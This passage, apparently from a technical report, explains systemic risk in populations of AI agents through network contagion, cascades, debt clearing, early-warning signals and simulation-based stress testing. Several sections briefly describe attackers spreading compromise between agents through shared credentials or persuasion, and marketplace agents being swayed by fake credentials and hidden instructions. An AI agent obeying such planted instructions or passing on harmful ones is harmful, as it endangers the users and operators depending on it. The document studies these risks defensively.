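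### Hubs

When a harmful instruction spreads by message, each node is an agent and each link is a channel between two agents. An agent fails when it adopts the instruction, which can happen after a single contact.

A hub, a node with far more links than most, is likely to catch the instruction early because it has many contacts, and then passes it on to many others. Its links count twice, so the square of their number matters. In the standard approximation, an outbreak can sustain itself once the infection rate per link, divided by the recovery rate, exceeds

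average number of links ÷ average of the squared number of links

A failure can keep spreading only if the rate at which it passes along each link, divided by the rate at which agents recover, exceeds a value called the epidemic threshold. If 1,000 agents have about six links each, the threshold is 0.17. If 990 of them have four links and the other ten have 200, the average is still about six, but the threshold drops to 0.014.

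In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no epidemic threshold in a class of scale-free networks. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), so a few nodes have very many links. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* extends the result to all such networks with γ above 2 and up to 3. As these networks grow, the average squared number of links per node grows without limit, and the threshold falls to zero.

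Real networks are finite, however, and the review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first pointing out that finite size restores a positive threshold. If γ is 2.5 and agents have between 1 and K links, the threshold is about 1/√K. That is 0.1 if the largest hub has 100 links and 0.01 if it has 10,000. A cap on hub size therefore keeps the threshold from approaching zero even if the population becomes very large.

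### Thresholds

Some failures spread to an agent only after more than one of its contacts has failed. Suppose many purchasing agents use the same data supplier. Each agent can see whether certain others still use the supplier, and drops it once a set share of those others have dropped it. Here a link means that one agent can see another's choice, and a failure means that an agent drops a good supplier. Watts (2002) analysed this kind of rule in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*.

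If agents fail once 18% of their neighbours have failed, a single failed neighbour is enough to topple an agent with five links (20%) but not one with six (under 17%). Watts calls agents that a single neighbour can topple "vulnerable". A lone failure can start to spread only through vulnerable agents, so a large cascade requires vulnerable agents connected to one another across the network.

Following a random link from a failed agent leads to an agent with k links with a probability proportional to k. If k is five or less, that agent fails too and can pass the failure to k − 1 others. On average, each early failure therefore exposes

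(sum of k(k − 1)pₖ for k up to 5) ÷ z

further agents to a failed neighbour through a vulnerable one, where pₖ is the share of agents with k links and z is the average number of links. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) describes this quantity as the reproduction number of the vulnerable agents. A large cascade is possible when it exceeds 1. The table gives its value when links are random.

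| Average number of links | Agents with five links or fewer | Reproduction number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.1 |

Large cascades are possible only when agents have between about 1 and 5.8 links on average. Below that range, vulnerable agents can't reach each other, and above it, hardly any agents are vulnerable because each has plenty of neighbours that haven't failed. In an ordinary epidemic, by contrast, extra links only help the infection spread (*Epidemic processes in complex networks*, 2014).

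Once a cascade has spread through the vulnerable agents, better-connected agents have several failed neighbours and fail too. In Watts's simulations, large cascades typically spread through the whole connected part of the network. Near the highest average number of links at which they could occur, large cascades were very rare but huge. With 1,000 agents and an average of 6.14 links per agent, only one shock in 1,000 trials set one off, and nothing distinguished that shock from the others beforehand. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports that cascades in finite networks can jump between clusters of vulnerable agents, and so occur even where the theory for infinite networks rules them out.

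Watts also found that failures can spread more easily when agents' thresholds vary more around the same average, because some well-connected agents then have low thresholds and pass the failure on. Variation in the number of links makes large cascades less likely, because the agents that fail easily have few links through which to spread the failure. Hubs pick up an instruction early, but they are hard to topple in his model. In a sparse network, however, they are the most likely agents to start a large cascade if they do fail.

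The rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to their opinion experiments has no sharp threshold. Under it, an agent would have a 50% chance of choosing an option with 18% support only if its bias towards that option was 0.64. With a conformity of β = 2, such an agent would choose the option 93% of the time in an evenly split group. So a threshold as low as 0.18 seems plausible only for changes agents already favour. The experiments didn't test the effect of the network, because every agent saw all the others.

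### Debts

A link can also represent a debt, in which case an agent fails when it can't pay in full. The debts would legally belong to the agents' owners, but the agents might decide who owes what to whom.

Suppose companies A and B use purchasing agents that trade on credit. Each company owes the other $50 and owes a supplier, C, another $50. A has $65 in cash and B has $55, so both can pay. Then A loses $40. How much A can pay now depends on how much B pays A, which depends on how much A pays B.

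Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proved that when companies owe each other money, a consistent set of payments always exists, and that there is only one under mild conditions. The textbook chapter *Clearing Payment Vector* lists the rules these payments follow: no company pays more than it has, its owners get nothing until it has paid its debts, and a company that falls short pays every creditor the same fraction of what it owes them.

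Under these rules, A pays $25 plus half of whatever B pays, and B pays $55 plus half of whatever A pays. The solution is $70 for A and $90 for B, so B defaults although it suffered no loss of its own. Working it out in rounds gives the same answer. If B paid in full, A would have $75, but then B would have only $92.50, which would leave A with $71.25, and so on. For both A and B, each drop is a quarter of the previous one, so the loop gain is 0.25. A's owners lose $15, B's owners lose $5, and C receives $20 less than it was due. If C had debts too, the losses could spread further.

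Whether more links help depends on the size of the loss. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, studied equal-sized banks with large debts to one another and to outside creditors, such as depositors, whom they must pay first. The critical loss equals the system's total surplus, n(a − v), where n is the number of banks, a is a bank's normal income and v is what it owes outsiders.

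If ten banks each have a surplus of $1 million, the critical loss is $10 million. The table shows how many banks default when one bank loses less or more than that amount.

| Who owes whom | Loss of $8.5 million | Loss of $12 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each bank owes only the next one, in a ring | 8 | 10 |
| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with debts only inside each group | 5 | 5 |

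When every bank owes every other, the smaller loss leaves a shortfall of $7.5 million. The nine other banks can absorb this, at about $0.83 million each. The larger loss exceeds the whole system's surplus, so all ten banks fail. Separate groups do worse with the smaller loss, but they do better with the larger one because the failed group's depositors bear more of it and the other five banks lose nothing.

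Acemoglu and colleagues note that this confirms a conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who called such networks "robust-yet-fragile". It also means that choosing the safest arrangement requires some idea of how large the losses might be. A record of easily absorbed small losses could encourage the dense links that do the most harm when losses are large.

### Load and mutual dependence

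A failed node may also leave behind work that other nodes have to take on. Suppose ten language model providers can each handle 100 requests a second, and agents switch to another provider when theirs fails. The providers are the nodes, and a link is an agent's option to switch. If each provider is receiving 85 requests a second when one fails, the other nine get about 94 each and keep running. If each is receiving 91, the other nine get just over 101 each and all of them fail.

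Load can spread unevenly. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review, describes a model by Holme and Kim in which a node's load is its betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest routes between other nodes run through it. A node fails when its load exceeds a limit. Traffic then takes other routes, so the next node to fail may be far from the first.

Two networks that depend on each other can also cause each other to fail, as when agents manage the power supply of the servers they run on. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a model in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if it and its partner each belong to the main connected cluster of their own network.

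A single network whose nodes have four random links on average keeps a main cluster until about 75% of its nodes have failed at random. If two such networks depend on each other, both collapse once about 39% of the nodes in one have failed. The collapse is abrupt, with the share of working nodes dropping from about 31% to almost zero at that point. Interdependent networks are more fragile when some nodes have many more links than others, because a hub may depend on a partner with very few links. The model gives no node a backup, so it probably overstates the danger to systems that have spare servers or batteries.

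### Links through common holdings

Two agents that have never traded with or messaged each other are still linked if they own the same assets. Suppose one fund sells shares quickly and lowers their price by 4%. A second fund that holds $5 of these shares for every $1 of its own money loses 20% of that money, and may have to sell as well. A map of debts would not show this link, and the model of Acemoglu and colleagues leaves it out.

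Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo describe the best-known case in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). On 7 and 8 August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models had unusually large losses, although the overall market moved little. The losses continued on 9 August, but many of the strategies recovered sharply the next day. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. In their account, the sales moved prices against funds with similar holdings, which then cut their own positions.

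They didn't have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. It lost money on the same days and then rebounded. The fast recovery supports their explanation, since prices probably wouldn't have bounced back so quickly if the funds had been reacting to real news about the companies. But the simulation can't show who sold first or why. AI trading agents could form the same kind of network if they reach similar conclusions about which shares to buy, even if their owners don't know each other.

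### Measured networks of AI agents

Most measurements come from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. *MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 of its agents over 30 days. The top 1% had about 10–12% of the links but 46% of the agent-to-agent betweenness. Estimates of the power-law exponent γ ranged from 1.95 to 2.83, mostly within the range where a very large network would have no epidemic threshold. However, the power law fitted the data poorly, and *MoltGraph* advises against relying on it.

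The direction of links matters too. An agent that comments on a post has presumably read it, so influence runs from the author to the commenter. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a few agents started exceptionally many interactions and that attention went to a limited set of recipients. Agents that start many interactions are exposed to many others, while those that receive the most attention can influence many others. An agent has to do both to speed up an outbreak as a hub does, and the two distributions alone don't show whether any agent does. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that ten sub-forums held 85% of all posts, but this concentration of activity doesn't show which agents are influential, because the most prolific agents may not be the most widely read.

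*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) infers from an average distance of 3.44 links between agents that information can spread quickly. Its other figures suggest that the danger was more limited, because feedback loops could have involved a few dozen agents at most. The reported density implies a sample of only about 380 agents, which fell into 366 strongly connected groups, meaning groups in which every member can reach every other by following the direction of the links. Almost every agent was therefore in a group by itself.

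These maps all show who interacted with whom, but not whether a failure would have passed between them. In the coding experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a single go-between was usually enough to stop a belief from spreading. That experiment tests network structure more directly, but it had only six agents.

Maps of posts and comments also miss agents' dependence on the same models and tools. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, suggest tracking this dependence with a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. If three models run 50%, 30% and 20% of the agents, the index is 0.38, about the same as for 2.6 models with equal shares. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, give no estimate for any real population and describe their paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

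### Shared models and contagion together

Nagaraj and Lee mainly study fleets of agents that share a model and can also infect one another, but they start with the shared model alone. If a fault in the model occurs in one period out of 100 and costs $100 per agent, the average loss over the worst 5% of periods is $20 per agent, ignoring other losses. Adding agents doesn't reduce this average, just as it doesn't average away correlated errors.

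They then add two routes for contagion. An attacker who controls one agent can exploit technical links, such as shared passwords, or persuade other agents to act. If each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion, neither route alone could sustain an outbreak. Together the two routes give 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of a large fleet. A security team that checked only the technical links would wrongly conclude that the fleet was safe.

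Contagion can also increase the damage from a shared fault. Suppose the fault would trigger an irreversible action in 5% of agents because of their configuration, and agents can persuade others to adopt it. If each exposed agent brings in 0.8 others on average, the exposed share rises to about 17%. This more than triples the extra harm from the fault, even though the contagion is too weak to sustain an outbreak alone.

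Their most surprising result is that using different models doesn't prevent harm from rising across all agents at once. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, interaction multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.6 under stress, the multiplier doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 for every agent.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested whether λ rises under stress. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for finance professionals. But in the artificial music market, models herded more than people did. Deference therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, so a value of λ measured in one setting may not apply in another.

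The contagion results also assume that links are random, without large hubs. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with ten hubs, a calculation based on the average number of links would underestimate the early growth of an outbreak by a factor of more than 11.

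## Warning signs before a population tips

A population's loop gain can rise for a long time before anything goes wrong, for example because more agents join a market or begin to pay more attention to one another. An operator may be unable to measure the gain directly but can still detect the rise, because the population takes longer to recover from small disturbances as the gain approaches 1. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It occurs near some tipping points, where a small further change in conditions moves the whole population to a different state.

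### Two signals from one equation

Let x be the distance of some quantity, such as a price or a number of waiting requests, from its normal level. A simple model of how it changes is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

where φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step, and the noise is a random push unrelated to anything earlier. The fraction φ plays the same part here as the loop gain did in the invented market. At φ = 1 a disturbance never fades.

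The first signal is autocorrelation, the correlation between each value of x and the next. Because the noise is unrelated to x(t), the covariance of x(t) and x(t+1) is φ times the variance of x. Dividing by that variance gives an autocorrelation of φ, which rises towards 1 as recovery slows.

The second signal is the variance of x, written V. The part of x that carries over has variance φ²V, and the noise has variance s². Because the two are unrelated, their variances add, so V = φ²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − φ²).

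| φ | Steps until half of a disturbance has gone | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

### From raw data to an alarm

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that such signals may exist for a wide class of systems, including ecosystems and financial markets. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) used the usual three-step method to compute these signals from share prices in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*.

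They took about 1,000 trading days before each crash and subtracted a smoothed version of the price, so that a long boom wouldn't count as variance. They then calculated the autocorrelation and variance of the remainder in a 500-day window, moved the window forward one day, and repeated. Finally, they tested for a trend with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of values that rise from the earlier to the later minus the share that fall. A series that only rises has a τ of 1. In the series 1.0, 1.3, 1.2, 1.6, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

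Neighbouring windows share 499 of their 500 days, so both signals drift smoothly and can produce a high τ by chance. Guttal and colleagues therefore compared their results with simulated series that had some of the same statistical properties as the real prices. A long window also delays the warning, because if recovery has slowed only in the past month, most of the data in the window still come from before the slowdown.

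### Lakes, beehives and a selection error

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the signals on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added top predators to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake after its food web had begun to change, but more than a year before the change was complete. Carpenter cautioned, in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring.

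Historical records of collapses also provide evidence, but they are easy to misread. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated 1,000 populations whose living conditions never changed, and 266 died out by chance. These were more likely than the survivors to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, although none had been approaching a tipping point. A stable population can die out only through a quick run of bad luck, which looks much like slow recovery if it fills enough of the period analyzed. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that a run of bad luck raises the variance even if the population then recovers, and a researcher who looks only at collapses will miss those cases.

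*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared temperatures inside five beehives that collapsed after a mite infestation with those inside five treated hives that survived. Two proposed warning signs, the variance and autocorrelation of temperature, often rose in both groups. The researchers scored each sign by the probability that it ranks a collapsing hive above a surviving one, where 0.5 is chance. Variance scored 0.32 on daily data and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, scoring 0.57 on daily data and 0.66 on the 20-minute readings.

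Ten hives are too few to determine which signal is best, but the researchers' simulations suggest that more hives wouldn't have helped. In a simulated colony heading for collapse, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, and a single year of data never produced a significant signal that lasted.

### Rising variance before market crashes

Guttal and colleagues found that variance rose strongly before the Dow Jones crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, while autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. Two other American indices and two European ones gave broadly similar results. Variance can rise without autocorrelation because, in the formula for V, doubling the size of the random pushes quadruples the variance but leaves φ unchanged. Guttal and colleagues infer that growing disturbances, rather than slower recovery, probably drove these crashes. *Critical slowing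 down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse* (Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis, 2020) reports the same pattern in cryptocurrency prices around the boom and bust of 2017.

Rising variance could still be a useful warning, whatever its cause. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods when variance rose very strongly. They count nine as warnings and seven as false alarms, and say that no major crash came without a warning. That count is generous, because one of the nine began over three years before the 1929 crash, another began more than four years before the 2000 crash, and a third preceded an Israeli crisis in 1983. Only seven of the 16 began within a year before a crash or lesser crisis.

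False alarms matter more when the event is rare. Suppose a population tips once in 500 weeks, and an alarm catches 90% of these events but goes off in 5% of ordinary weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, it will catch about two events and give about 50 false alarms. Such an alarm might justify a closer look at the logs, but it would hardly justify a shutdown.

### Did VPIN warn of the Flash Crash?

A measure called VPIN uses orders instead of prices. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how much of each block was initiated by buyers and how much by sellers, and averages the imbalance across blocks. If sellers initiated 70% of a block and buyers 30%, the imbalance is 0.4. A high average is supposed to mean that better-informed traders are taking money from market makers, who may then withdraw.

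Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who invented VPIN, reported in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011) that it was abnormally high in the hours before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), finding that VPIN reached its record after the crash and that it predicted volatility mainly because it follows trading intensity. The inventors published a rejoinder defending the measure.

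The two claims about timing don't quite contradict each other, since a measure can be high before a crash and higher after it. The objection about trading intensity is more serious. The VPIN calculation uses price changes to infer who started the trades, so a violent price move can raise the measure by itself. A single crash can't settle the matter. VPIN would have to give better warnings than volume and volatility alone across many days, including quiet ones.

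### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Bury, Sujith and colleagues had a neural network learn the warning signs from simulated data. They generated many series from random equations and trained the network to distinguish those heading for a tipping point from those that were not. It also predicted which kind of transition was coming. In their tests on other models and some real records, it generally did better than variance and autocorrelation.

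Later evidence is less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues tested many indicators on plankton records in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023). Most of the indicators did no better than chance, and a different machine-learning classifier performed poorly. They also found few transitions of the kind the theory describes. A classifier trained on simulated tipping points has little to detect when a system collapses in another way.

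### What an operator of agents could log

Operators can estimate the loop gain, g, from message volume if the logs record which messages are responses to earlier ones. Suppose people send a group of agents 40 messages an hour, and the agents' replies to them and to one another bring the total to 400. The total equals the number of messages people send multiplied by 1/(1 − g), so g is 1 − 40/400 = 0.9. If the total rises to 800 while people still send 40, the gain has reached 0.95.

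Agreement is also easy to track. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) measured the share of film ratings that matched the majority after each new rating, and tested whether that share kept rising. Copies of one model tend to agree even if they never communicate, so an operator would need a comparison group of agents that can't see other agents' ratings.

Measuring recovery time requires a deliberate disturbance, small enough to be safe. The server in the retry-storm example can answer 35 requests per step. With 30 new requests per step, it clears a test queue of 100 in 20 steps, but with 34 it needs 100 steps. An operator who repeated this test every day would notice the spare capacity disappearing.

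Slowing may come very late, however. Suppose that agents follow the opinion rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted, with β = 2, and that all of them reconsider once per step. They are stuck with option B despite a bias towards A. Then φ equals β(1 − m²), where m is the margin between the two camps. At a bias of 0.2, three quarters of the way to the tipping point, φ is only 0.48, and an operator would see nothing unusual. φ reaches 0.82 at a bias of 0.26, and the population switches when the bias is just below 0.27. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting variables, too, the signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

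### Measurements on language-model agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for slowing in simulated communities of GPT-4o agents, which had to obtain resources every day to stay in the population. They used prompts to remove a particular value, such as benevolence, from about half the agents. They also estimated how many agents a healthy community could lose before it headed for collapse.

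| Value removed | Autocorrelation of population size | Agents it could lose before collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 |
| Power | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| None | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 |

The communities fall in the order the theory predicts, with the most fragile recovering most slowly. But both columns come from the same set of simulations, and the study compares different communities instead of following one as it weakens. The researchers measured deviations from an average population, so slow growth or decline would also raise the autocorrelation. A difference between 0.985 and 0.989 would also be hard for an operator to act on.

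Another approach is to calculate the tipping point. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked single agents whether they would share a political post, given how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. They used one small open model, Mistral 7B, and repeated each question 200 times. From the answers, they could predict how far posts would spread through networks of 1,000 such agents, and what fraction of agents had to start sharing a post before it reached at least half the network. In networks with hubs, this fraction ranged from about 6% to 15%, depending on the post.

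The prediction failed if it ignored how many accounts an agent followed. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it too, but one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time. Baumann and Starnini's agents also had no memory, so a single answer reliably predicted their behaviour in the network. Agents that remember earlier exchanges would be harder to predict this way.

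*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) gives another reason to measure agents in the setting where they will work. Yang changed a neighbour's stated opinion on a 100-point scale and recorded how far the agent's own opinion followed. For each point of change, the agent's response ranged from 0.15 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that DeepSeek agents would converge more readily. But in discussions among six agents, the Claude group ended close together and the DeepSeek group stayed far apart. Measuring how an agent responded to a whole group's written arguments predicted the outcome much better. The evidence for this reversal is only suggestive across the 15 models with both measurements, but it is a good reason not to estimate a group's loop gain from pairs.

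### Failures that give no such warning

A common-mode failure can happen without first affecting recovery. The agents with the date bug would respond normally to every test disturbance until three o'clock. A large shock can also tip a population that is far from its tipping point. The retry-storm server clears small queues quickly until the surge that overwhelms it, and the agents that sold everything after one fake headline needed no gradual build-up.

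Some gains rise too fast to detect with a rolling window. If a vendor updates the model behind every agent overnight, the new φ takes effect at once, but almost all the data in the window is from before the update. When crypto buyers withdraw their bids within minutes, the gain can pass 1 before a daily measurement detects the rise.

Herding can produce crashes without warning even when conditions stay the same. Guttal and colleagues simulated a market whose traders switch between optimism and pessimism according to how many others hold the opposite view. Across 5,000 simulated crashes, neither variance nor autocorrelation showed a consistent trend beforehand.

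Contagion may give no measurable warning before a harmful instruction arrives, because the population looks the same whether the instruction's reproduction number (R0) would be 0.5 or 2. Small outbreaks that die out provide an estimate of R0, because those that start from one agent reach an average of 1/(1 − R0) agents. This estimate applies only to instructions about as persuasive as those already seen.

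In loops that overcorrect, variance rises before the system tips, but autocorrelation falls. The devices that all respond to a delayed electricity price push demand too low after it has been too high, so φ is negative. As φ falls towards −1, the variance grows just as it does near +1, because it depends on φ². An operator who had set an alarm only for rising autocorrelation would mistake the fall in autocorrelation for a sign of stability.

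## Simulating agent populations before deployment

A simulation can expose some failures that give no warning in a running population. The agents with the date bug, for example, would fail in any simulated day that ran past three o'clock. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes using simulated economies to find instability and cascading failures before agents handle real money.

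### A stress test, step by step

Suppose a company plans to let 2,000 purchasing agents order parts from ten suppliers. The agents can see how much stock each supplier has left, and the company worries about panic buying, in which stock falls, agents order extra to be safe, and stock falls further. The company could test for this in six steps.

1. Choose the harm and a way to measure it. Here the harm is a shortage, meaning a week in which suppliers can't fill 20% of orders.
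2. Build the environment (stock, prices and delivery times) and the contact network, which sets which suppliers each agent can see and which agents can exchange messages.
3. Fill it with the agents the company intends to use, with the same instructions, memory and tools.
4. Vary the number of agents, how often they decide, the mix of models and the shocks, such as a fire that destroys half of one supplier's stock.
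5. Repeat each combination with new random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events.
6. Run the same agents in isolation. Each one sees how stock would develop after the same fire if everybody else ordered normal amounts, and the tester then adds up their orders.

If shortages occur in 40% of the ordinary runs and 5% of the isolated ones, most shortages in the ordinary runs come from agents reacting to one another. The shortages that occur even in isolation are common-mode failures.

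The simulated environment needs exact bookkeeping. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), a study of 100 agents sustaining an economy over weeks, points out that two earlier economic simulations don't conserve money in each transaction. In such a simulation, a bookkeeping error could be mistaken for a crisis.

Such tests take a lot of computation. If 800 agents each make one decision an hour, a simulated week takes 134,400 decisions. Three population sizes, two speeds, three mixes of models and three shocks make 54 combinations, and running each combination with 20 seeds takes 1,080 runs.

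### What the main platforms can show

ABIDES simulates a stock exchange's order book and the delay before each trader's message arrives, so it suits questions about speed. ABIDES-Economist extends the approach to whole economies with agents that learn.

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of the social networks X and Reddit that supports up to a million language-model agents. The agents can take 21 kinds of action, and a recommendation system chooses which posts each agent sees. This makes the simulator useful for studying herding and contagion in networks with hubs. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that only some of the million agents are active at any time, and that not every action involves a call to a language model.

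*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) used the AgentTorch platform to simulate COVID-19 in New York City with 8.4 million agents, sorted into archetypes such as people of one age group and gender. *Large Population Models* (2025) explains that the simulator asks a language model several times how each archetype would respond, and every agent then draws its action from those answers. This takes fewer model calls than asking about each agent separately, but it can miss unusual behaviour. If a reaction has a 1% chance and the simulator asks 20 times, there is an 82% chance that the reaction never comes up. In an archetype of 100,000 agents, none would then show it, although about 1,000 should.

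Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used it to test markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with five runs per condition. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time, so sellers would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their products. Customers' total benefit also fell when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The platform is good at finding biases like these that many agents share, but the experiments couldn't show a feedback loop building up over time, because neither the agents nor the market adapted to earlier purchases.

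### A bank run with 15 depositors

FRAIL, a newer platform, tests feedback directly because each agent's choice changes the other agents' finances. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) used it to run three tests on seven models from six families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank pays first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal leaves it weaker. It would survive if the depositors stayed. They can't communicate, and they see only their own position and the bank's public accounts from the round before.

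In the debt test, eight lenders hold loans that fall due at different times over seven rounds, and each can demand repayment or wait another round. In the crowdfunding test, 15 investors have nine rounds to pledge one unit each to a project that needs 14. If the project doesn't start, they get their pledges back.

All the agents in a run used the same model, and each model had five runs per test.

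| Test | Runs that failed, out of 35 |
| --- | --- |
| Bank run | 77% |
| Debt | 83% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% |

The bank failed in every run with four of the seven models, and survived in eight of 15 runs with the other three. Fu and colleagues think crowdfunding went better because hesitating does no immediate damage, whereas each early exit from the bank or the loan removes money that the others depend on.

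The percentages don't estimate how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues chose the settings so that both survival and failure were possible. Five runs are also very few, so a model that failed all five could still have a true failure rate of only 55%.

A tester learns more from comparing conditions. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. In the debt test, an agreement organised by the borrower worked better than a coalition of lenders, so a remedy that works in one simulated market may not be the best choice in another.

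FRAIL also offers a rough version of the isolated baseline. Each agent reports a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator uses it to draw the actual choice. No agent has seen a withdrawal in the first round, so a high probability then would suggest caution shared by all copies of the model. A rise in later rounds would suggest that agents were reacting to the bank's decline.

### Failures that begin above a certain size

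FRAIL tests have at most 15 depositors, lenders or investors. Tests this small can miss failures that only occur with hundreds of agents, as the ten-trader test of the invented market did. Safeguards can also stop working as a population grows. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studied gossip, which can discourage cheating if victims warn others. In a simulation with simple rules, each victim told four agents. Relevant gossip was available for 75% of decisions with 10 agents, but for 1.3% with 1,000 agents. A public record kept the figure near 93% at every population size.

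The same problem appeared with language-model agents. In a group of eight, reports about one cheat led to ten punishments. In a group of 64, the agents made 945 decisions and had no report to act on in any of them. A company that tested only the small group would have concluded that the agents police themselves.

Wu and Xiao propose a way to predict such failures without running the large population. They multiply how often a piece of information reaches a decision by how much it changes that decision. They can often get the first number from the program's code, and they get the second by querying single agents. For gossip, the population at which the safeguard fails is proportional to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts, so doubling the reach from four agents to eight should double the population in which the safeguard works. When they applied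 the method to another team's model, the predicted population size was too low by a factor of two to two and a half. The method is therefore accurate enough to help choose which sizes to simulate, but not to establish that a particular size is safe.

### Failures that are rare

If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

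Some statistical methods need fewer runs. One of them, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then gives those runs less weight. In the simplest case, the company knows that a serious fire hits one of its suppliers about once in 1,000 weeks. It simulates 300 weeks that begin with a fire, and 60 end in a shortage. The estimated shortage rate is 20% of one in 1,000, or one in 5,000 weeks. This estimate covers only shortages that begin with a fire, so the tester still has to think of other causes.

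Splitting works for failures that build up in stages. If 10 of 100 simulated weeks reach a point where 5% of orders go unfilled, the tester saves those 10 states and starts 100 new runs from them with new seeds. If 10 of these reach 10% unfilled, the tester saves and restarts again. If 10 of the last 100 then reach 20%, the estimated rate of shortages is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At that rate, 300 ordinary runs would have had a 74% chance of producing no shortage. The method suits software agents because a tester can copy their memory and files exactly. It can't help with the date bug, which has no intermediate stage.

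### When a cheaper model stands in

To save money, a tester may simulate the agents with a cheaper model than the deployed one, or without a language model. *GenWorld* (2026) describes MobileCity, a traffic simulator that runs faster partly by switching off its language models in large runs, which makes the simulated behaviour somewhat less realistic.

A weaker model doesn't always give a more pessimistic result. In the simulated marketplace, GPT-4o and two small open models were easily swayed by fake credentials and hidden instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. But GPT-4o handled long lists of search results far better than Sonnet 4 did. In the 13-model Music Lab, herding also varied widely by model. Testers who use a weaker model therefore can't correct for the difference with a fixed safety margin. It seems safer to search for dangerous conditions with the weaker model,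 then rerun the worst of them and a sample of the others with the model that will be deployed.

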